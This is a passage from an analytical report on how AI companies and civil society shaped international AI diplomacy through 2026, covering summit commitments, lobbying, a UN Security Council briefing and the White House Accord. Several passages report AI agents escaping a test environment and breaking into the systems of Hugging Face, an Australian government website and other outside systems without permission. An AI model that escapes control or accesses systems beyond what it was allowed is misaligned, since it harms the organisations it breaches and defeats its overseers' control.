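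The leading labs also gave up little by signing. OpenAI's Anna Makanju noted that the company had adopted its Preparedness Framework the year before, so for OpenAI the commitments largely turned an existing practice into an international norm. Companies without such a policy had more to do, which may be why several safety organisations welcomed the commitments. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, praised the companies for agreeing to set "red lines". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also welcomed the commitments, but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

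In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said companies would decide when not to release a model, while countries would agree on the thresholds at which a risk became severe. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the summit's statement contained no such thresholds.

### How well companies kept the Seoul commitments

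At the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories and gave none more than a B-minus. Six received an F, according to the group's announcement in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 that had published a safety policy by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral, IBM and Samsung were among the original signatories missing from the list. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai) had published a policy either, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found.

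Publication was the easiest part of the promise to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the contents of 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them, and drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though they say this may be natural in a young field, since the other industries have had decades to improve. Their more serious objection is that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

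Companies had made similar promises to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on public evidence and largely agreed with an earlier investigation by MIT Technology Review, which had found progress on watermarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Such scores can miss work that companies keep secret, but a promise of transparency means little if outsiders can't see what a company has done.

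The Seoul commitments did have a lasting effect through legislation. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now also address safety frameworks. Lawmakers adopted a tool that the labs had designed. This is a success both for those who wanted binding rules and for the labs, whose approach became the starting point.

### Paris: investment and two refusals

France invited more than 1,000 people to the third summit and widened the agenda to include jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. Campaigners had more opportunities to contribute beforehand, through a steering committee and working groups. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judge that these groups' impact varied and that access to the main summit was restricted.

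Civil society groups got some of what they wanted in Paris. The French government helped launch Current AI, a public-interest partnership with an initial $400 million, and the statement covered human rights and sustainability. The AI Now Institute recalls that many campaigners thought such projects would fail unless governments also limited the market power of the largest technology companies. The summit produced no agreement on limiting that power. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France, and the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU.

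China and India endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation, particularly in Europe, could hold the industry back. The British government said the statement was unclear on global governance and didn't go far enough on national security. National security also concerns the defence establishment, but Britain's explanation doesn't show that defence officials were behind the decision.

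The change of president explains the American refusal better than the companies' influence does. The Biden administration had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. The companies' structural power changed much less in the nine months between Seoul and Paris. Many companies did want lighter regulation, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity because it paid too little attention to the risks.

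### New Delhi: development, access and chief executives

India opened the fourth summit to the public. About 600,000 people attended, along with delegations from more than 100 countries, and the organisers focused on development and the spread of AI. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. More joined later, and New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, reported a total of 91.

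The United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed the declaration, though the American delegation had hardly softened its position. Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." But the declaration obliged nobody to do anything, which made broad support easier to win and gave his government little to object to. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times and doesn't mention safety or human rights. On security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that "enable innovation".

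Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, made their own promises to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their systems better in neglected languages and cultures. Both promises could be useful, particularly outside the English-speaking world, but neither limits what a company may build. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published usage data in 2025. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control of AI in the corridors, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful and called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both men.

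Companies were also far more visible than campaigners. Apar Gupta, founder of the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed the programme of 793 public events in his article for The Wire, *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). Government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Chief executives had their own round table, with no comparable meeting for civil society. Gupta is a critic of the Indian government and was writing before the summit opened, but his figures do show whom the organisers considered important.

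The sharpest complaint was about 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society was not allowed to attend. *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19* (Panda, 2026) reports that the Indian official S. Krishnan had said the day before that the venue needed "a secured environment", and had limited entry to dignitaries, official delegates and accredited media. Krishnan was explaining why the general public couldn't enter and wasn't responding to the campaigners. Security is a plausible reason to keep out a crowd, since nearly 250,000 people had come on one earlier day, but it doesn't explain why executives could enter and civil society groups could not.

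India set up working groups and expert groups for the 2026 summit and included civil society sessions in the official programme. Hickok and colleagues also held their own event for more than 400 people. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) is somewhat too harsh in saying that strong civil society engagement on rights was "woefully absent from the start". But Hickok and colleagues argue that this activity had no route into the declaration. They call this a "participation paradox", in which hosts invite campaigners to speak on panels but exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026) adds that the summit's only all-women panel, where speakers raised this exclusion, was held in a remote room in the last session of the last day.

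Access to AI for poorer countries was a priority for the Indian government and many developing countries, so it would be wrong to conclude that companies wrote the agenda. But the agenda also suited American companies, which could present their products as the way to provide that access. Kratsios urged countries to build their own AI capability by buying the best available technology, and offered American finance to help. India expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years, much of it probably from its own conglomerates. Economic ministries and companies both gained from the summit without needing a strict declaration.

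### From safety institutes to security institutes

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain, the United States, Singapore and others founded public institutes meant to reduce governments' dependence on the labs' expertise. At the Seoul summit, leaders agreed to connect the institutes in a network. The institutes could examine models themselves, but only if developers gave them access.

Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Singh and colleagues describe CAISI's approach as friendlier to innovation and say it prioritizes national security.

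The institutes changed less than their new names suggest. Ministers in Seoul had already listed biological and chemical weapons among the severe risks, along with AI that evades human oversight. Rights groups lost the most, because they were interested in the institutes mainly out of concern about bias and discrimination. Campaigners against catastrophic risk lost less, since much of what they worry about also counts as a security threat.

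In the United States, the change later put economic and defence officials ahead of the civilian scientists, though no summit had decided this. CAISI had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. The order gives the lead to the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. CAISI's parent body has only a consultative role, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In July, it wasn't clear whether the scheme would use CAISI's tests at all.

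### What researchers found about company influence

Summit texts and guest lists show little of what companies do between meetings. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. Fifteen experts named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence, 13 named direct advocacy, 10 named influence over academics and nine named the management of information. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others.

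The interviews record expert opinion from before Trump's second term, and they share the weakness that Dür found in studies of reputation. Still, the experts' emphasis on agenda-setting fits the summits, where companies rarely had to defeat a proposal that governments had already written.

Researchers have better records for the EU AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count measures only access. Documents that Time published in June 2023 are better evidence of influence. They show that OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 model were not in themselves high-risk. The European Parliament's later draft did not classify them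 as high-risk. This sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but Microsoft and Google had argued much the same, so the draft might have been the same without OpenAI's lobbying.

Companies didn't get everything they wanted. In November 2023, about two weeks after Bletchley, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. This would have suited two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The EU's final AI Act still imposed binding duties on such developers, with stricter ones for the most capable models.

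The contest then moved to the code of practice, which explains how developers can meet those duties. *Coded for Privileged Access* (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 2025) reported that model developers had special workshops with the experts drafting the code, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak with them. The developers would have to carry out the tests, which was a practical reason to consult them separately. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

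## How did AI companies gain a direct voice in diplomacy in 2026?

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, AI companies mostly offered investment and access to their products. Seven months later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that people could lose control of AI and asked governments for common safety standards. The next week, both companies signed a safety accord with President Trump. Companies had lobbied governments about AI for years, but rarely so publicly or at such a high level. They became more prominent partly because of a series of failures in their own systems.

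### From the July incident to the September calls

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) left an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar incident in August.

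Diplomats discussing loss of control previously had to rely on predictions and laboratory experiments, but now they had an incident with a victim. The Center on International Cooperation notes that the UN's Scientific Panel published an account of the incident just as the General Assembly opened in September. The Panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, but its account hardly needed a recommendation to have an effect.

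Employees were the first in the industry to ask for international action. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research behind their successors. They spoke for themselves, so the letter didn't commit any company to slow down.

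In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (2026).

Companies that ask for a slowdown usually say they don't slow down alone because they would lose customers, investors and researchers to their rivals, and the technology would arrive just as soon. If every lab slowed at once, none would fall behind. But competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and an agreement among American labs wouldn't bind Chinese ones. On this view, only governments can arrange a slowdown, and it would work only if several of them acted together.

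Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, rejects the explanation. He told the Security Council that the race was "the product of choices", including the companies' own, and added, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Bengio is right that no law stops a lab from delaying a model. But the companies are probably also right that a lab acting alone would lose a lot and change little. This is the stronger argument for involving diplomats.

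### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The Security Council may invite people who can inform it, but a company has no right to speak there. The country that holds the Council's monthly presidency usually proposes whom to invite. France held it in September 2026 and called a meeting of ministers for the week when world leaders were in New York.

France first had to explain why AI belonged in the UN Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A European diplomat gave another reason in Reuters' *AI leaders to brief UN Security Council on artificial intelligence capabilities, safeguards* (2026), asking whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war.

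Four people briefed the Council. Bengio spoke first, then Altman, who had come to New York, and then Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, by video link. The table draws mainly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | What he asked governments for | What he said about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Scientific Panel | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them; agreements that promote AI designed to be safe; licences for frontier AI | They admit that the risks are catastrophic but have no convincing technical solution |
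| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing weaknesses and threats | They should build a system only with strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; ways for states to test models and verify promises; common test standards; notice of serious incidents | Capabilities could advance faster than developers can control them |
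| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; compulsory sharing of the full record of an agent's actions; more use of open-source AI | They shouldn't keep ever more capable systems entirely behind closed doors |

All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel soon afterwards. Dür warned that groups can get what they want by luck. That is probably what happened here, because Reuters had reported before the meeting that the two governments were already discussing a channel.

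On other points, the executives' proposals suited their businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic know how to test frontier models, and common test standards would make that knowledge more valuable. Hugging Face makes money from the open-source AI that Delangue recommended. This doesn't make the proposals bad. Amodei's plan to let states examine models and verify commitments would also expose Anthropic to more inspection than the drug companies would accept for the biological weapons protocol.

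The executives also disagreed about how to describe the danger. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Delangue warned against science-fiction imagery and decisions based on fear. He was more worried about what he called an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

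Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were telling governments that companies could not be left to prevent disaster by themselves, and "they are right". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to write rules together under the UN.

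The two countries that matter most for frontier AI were less helpful. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said concern about control was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". Instead, he offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

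China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured international governance. He warned against "digital hegemony", meaning powerful countries using their lead in AI to dominate others. He also called for more open-source cooperation and for technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). At another Council debate two months later, he asked countries to support the UN as the "main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). In principle, China was closer than the United States to what the American executives wanted. But it put more weight on fair access and the rights of states, and did not indicate that companies should help write the rules.

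Russia was more explicit about who should decide. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency, Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should set controls at the national level and that any dialogue should be between governments. Russia has made similar arguments against NGOs in the Geneva weapons talks. Applied to AI, those arguments would also exclude frontier labs.

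### How the Council's meetings changed after 2023

Companies first spoke to the UN Security Council about AI well before 2026. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the briefers. He said that governments shouldn't leave the development of AI to companies alone. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, briefed a second meeting, which the United States convened in December 2024. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists both meetings, along with several informal ones.

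The companies' share of the speaking time grew. Clark was one of three briefers in 2023, with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2026, three of the four briefers were executives who led their companies.

The subject also became narrower. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2023 debate on the risks and rewards of AI in general, in which Guterres drew attention to hate speech and disinformation. The 2026 meeting was the Council's first about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Frontier labs have more to say about those risks than about most subjects, because they build the systems and find many of the faults. Human rights groups would have had a better claim to a seat at a meeting on hate speech.

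The briefers on 23 September included no campaign organisations or defence officials. Bengio was the nearest to an exception because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, but he was there for the Scientific Panel. The military's absence mattered less, since governments could consult their defence ministries before speaking.

A Chinese scientist took part in 2023, but China had no briefer in 2026. According to Reuters' sources, two leading Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had been invited and DeepSeek was expected to speak, though one source warned that the plans might still change. On the same day, a French official gave a list of four speakers, none from a Chinese company. The list, published in The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), proved correct. Neither the companies nor the Chinese government has explained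 what happened.

The meeting was a briefing, so the Council had nothing to vote on. The executives gained a public hearing and the sympathy of at least two governments, but the American veto remained an obstacle to any binding decision.

### The White House Accord

Six days later, on 29 September, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. The executives who signed were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that frontier labs use. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

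The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover computer security, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by models to enter other systems.
- A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
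- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

These four layers resemble how banks manage financial risk: one team runs the controls, another checks them, and an outside auditor reviews both. The arrangement can work well when the auditor is independent and someone punishes companies that ignore the findings. The accord has no penalties, and none of its layers gives a government agency the right to inspect anything. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they will help decide what counts as a good audit.

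The accord probably changed less at some companies than at others. OpenAI, for example, already had a board committee on safety and security. Companies with weaker oversight have more to do to keep their word, and the record of the Seoul commitments gives some reason to doubt that they will.

Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He named no members, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), and the accord doesn't define the board's powers. A board of company executives would extend self-regulation, but one with independent scientists and the power to see test results could provide the outside check that the accord lacks.

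The accord is a national document and binds no other country. It still matters for diplomacy because it was the American government's alternative to the international standards that Britain, France and two of the signatories had wanted a week earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation. The text acknowledges that turning its measures into laws may eventually make sense. If Congress or a foreign government does so, it will start from a structure the companies have already accepted, as lawmakers did with the safety frameworks from Seoul.

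Public opinion gave Trump a reason to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Congressional elections were five weeks away. The accord let the president show concern about safety without passing a rule, and it let companies answer critics without a regulator. Because both sides had reasons to sign, the accord isn't good evidence that either dominated the other.

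### Where the companies' power comes from

Frontier labs know things that governments can't easily find out. They test a model for months before anyone outside can use it, so they usually know first what it can do and how it has gone wrong. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in June 2026. Australia said it learned of the breach months after it happened, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 23 September. A government in this position depends on the company to tell it about an attack on its systems.

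The labs also control most of the testing, since public institutes depend on them for access and they often know best which tests to run. The American early-access scheme reduces this imbalance a little, though a month is a short time for testing. The accord's outside auditors may also help, but auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient.

The companies also have economic weight. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September and had set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Governments want the investment that follows, which gives the companies the structural power that Lindblom described. On the day of the accord, Trump repeated his support for more data centres despite local opposition.

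Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Google, SpaceX and Meta were among the listed sponsors of the event where Trump launched a new government AI tool, also on 29 September.

Much of the election money went to super PACs, committees that may raise unlimited sums if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one light national framework in place of stricter state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is therefore funding both sides, although the side that wants fewer rules started with far more money.

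Donations are better evidence of access than of influence. Brockman gave millions to Trump's committee and signed the accord. Amodei, whom Basu describes as a "MAGA bogeyman", signed the same text and attended the same lunch. Trump needed Anthropic in the photograph because an accord on frontier AI would have looked incomplete without one of the leading labs, so having a strong model seems to have helped Anthropic as much as a large donation would have.

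### Two opposite charges of capture

Critics on both sides accuse the companies of regulatory capture, but they mean nearly opposite things by it.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, thinks some labs exaggerate the danger to get strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. He accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. He repeated the charge after Amodei proposed legislation in November 2026 that would provide for outside testing and let the government block risky training, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

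AI regulation can benefit the leading companies. A large company can hire a compliance department more easily than a start-up can, and a limit on new models might preserve the lead of whichever companies are ahead when it begins, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026. Their warnings about AI's dangers can also help sell their products, because a model that might endanger the world sounds capable.

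Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic had supported rules with exemptions for small companies. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions address the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but not the complaint about locking in the ranking of the largest firms, because a big company that enters late would still face the limit.

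There is now less reason to suspect that the warnings are marketing. Bengio, who has no product to sell, told the Council that the dangerous behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it. Hugging Face, the victim of one incident, had good reason to check the facts. Anthropic also told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in documents for investors to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's executives think a disaster is.

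Many civil society critics fear instead that companies will get rules that are too weak. They object to closed meetings between governments and industry, voluntary promises, and standards that the companies help write. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 were also mostly worried about weak rules. From this point of view, the accord is a plain example of capture, because the companies run the controls, pay the auditors and meet to set the standards, and the government cannot enforce any of it.

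The companies say that voluntary rules are only the beginning. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Altman had said the week before that governments accountable to their people must shape the main decisions. Sacks viewed the accord differently and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", which suggests that the administration may regard the matter as largely settled.

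The measures governments had adopted by early December 2026 fit the civil society charge better than Sacks's. The American government had given the labs a voluntary accord, not the strict law that would supposedly entrench them. But capture isn't the only explanation for a weak accord. Trump himself opposed new AI rules and saw American dominance in AI as part of his legacy. Two of the leading companies had asked for more international regulation than he would allow, which makes it hard to say that the industry had captured his government. The accord does match what Meta and other companies opposed to a slowdown wanted, though Trump might have chosen the same policy without them.

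### What the companies couldn't do

The labs agree on too little to act as one group, so negotiators who want the industry's advice must choose which company to believe. Zuckerberg opposed Amodei's slowdown, and Delangue wanted open systems while others preferred restrictions. The accord's six signatories could all accept controls and audits, but none of its four layers concerns the pace of development, which had divided them earlier in the month. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made a separate proposal for evolving limits on AI's abilities.

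Competition also weakens the labs' promises. On the day of the accord, Altman presented new OpenAI products that act more independently, while The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay costs OpenAI money but doesn't slow its research.

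The US government's opposition was a harder limit on the companies' influence. The chief executives of two of the world's most valuable companies called for international standards at the Security Council, and the United States rejected the idea at the same meeting. The companies could seek help from Britain, France or the EU, but none of these can negotiate with China on behalf of the United States. US officials can also put pressure on a lab, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. A company is heard most in diplomacy when it agrees with its government, so its separate influence is difficult to measure.

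Chinese companies have a different relationship with the state. Several declined to meet advisers to the US Congress who visited China in the summer of 2026. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that observers saw the refusal as a new approach to technology diplomacy. The United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models at the time, so the companies also had commercial and legal reasons to be careful.

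Beijing didn't seem to object in principle to a Chinese company appearing at the Security Council. The state-run Global Times welcomed the prospect, and Chinese experts quoted in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) saw it as a sign of the firms' growing role. But at the Council, no Chinese executive publicly asked for a slowdown or contradicted Fu, whereas Altman and Amodei in effect contradicted Kratsios. If DeepSeek's engineers disagree with their government about what an agreement should contain, foreign negotiators are unlikely to hear about it.

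Chinese firms can still affect the talks through their products. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). An agreement that covered only the companies present would have excluded the model that helped stop the attack.

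## What have civil society groups and independent scientists been able to change?

Long before executives told the Security Council in September 2026 that people could lose control of AI, campaigners and scientists were giving the same warning. They have helped put that danger and the protection of children on the diplomatic agenda, but have had much less success in getting governments to accept specific limits. They have worked mainly through public appeals, UN meetings, scientific advice and pressure on their own governments.

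### Two public appeals

In September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to ever permit. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

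Some of the signatories work in the industry, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, the Chinese developer previously known as Zhipu, signed as an organisation, though it was one of the companies that had promised a safety policy in Seoul but not published one.

The appeal's organisers gave examples of possible red lines, including AI control of nuclear weapons and chatbots that manipulate children, but endorsed none of them. They wanted scientists and diplomats to define the red lines. This made the appeal easy to sign but left governments without a text to adopt. The landmine campaigners, by contrast, had asked for a ban on one weapon.

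The organisers did suggest a timetable, which makes the appeal easier to assess:

| Suggested step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Governments endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 | The declaration didn't mention safety |
| The UN Scientific Panel publishes a brief on red lines that inspectors could verify | The Panel's first brief was about AI agents escaping control |
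| The Global Dialogue sets out red lines in an outcome document in July 2026 | The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, which governments didn't negotiate |
| A UN resolution or a group of ministers opens the way to treaty talks by the end of 2026 | None of the main talks had produced either by early December |

The organisers give a more positive account. They report contacts with diplomats from over 20 countries and six workshops in six months, which they say "independently" identified the same six areas of risk. But the organisers convened the workshops themselves, which makes the agreement less striking. They also list JD Vance, the American vice-president, among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris or his government's rejection of global governance.

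The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, at least until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed within a few months. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

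No government had adopted such a ban by early December 2026. The term "superintelligence" did enter official language, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence lets its signatories go on building more capable models. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits, which came closer to what those who signed the call for a ban wanted. By then, however, OpenAI's own agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which was probably a stronger reason for the proposal than the call for a ban.

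Both appeals therefore do badly on preference attainment, but they may have done better at agenda-setting. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. It is hard to show how much the appeals contributed, because Guterres had spoken about AI risks for years and that summer's incidents had illustrated the dangers more vividly than an open letter could.

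### What campaigners gained at the first Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, gave campaigners unusually wide access to governments. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 1,000 non-state bodies took part, alongside delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* shows that these bodies included companies, universities and international organisations, so the number of campaign groups was smaller.

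Non-state groups had far more opportunity to contribute to the UN dialogue than to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which gives NGOs 90 minutes a year. The organisers received 1,532 written submissions beforehand. Civil society sent the largest share, and more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Geneva meeting included 59 side events and a plenary for both governments and non-state speakers. A state and a non-state representative jointly chaired each of the four thematic discussions, and participants could sign up to speak.

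Five coalitions of civil society groups complained that they had few opportunities to deal directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous peoples were poorly represented. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas, to tell speakers when they were on the list, and to stop changing panels at short notice.

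The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September that identified four "areas of emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds promise for development if governments also weigh its risks. The second is that poorer countries lack infrastructure, computing power and skills, and need investment and cooperation. The third concerns human rights, "in particular protecting children from AI-related harms". The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

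The five coalitions published their requests on 31 July, more than five weeks before the summary came out, so readers can compare the two.

| What the coalitions wanted | What the four areas of convergence contain |
|---|---|
| Protection of children from harmful and manipulative AI | Children are the only group named |
| Human rights law as the foundation of AI rules | Human rights "must be considered", with no reference to legal duties |
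| Help for poorer countries to build and govern their own AI and data | Investment, skills and access to technology, but nothing on communities' rights over data |
| Bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring | Nothing |
| Binding accountability for companies | Nothing |
| Compulsory assessments of effects on rights and the environment | Nothing |
| A precautionary approach as the starting point | A call to weigh opportunities against risks |

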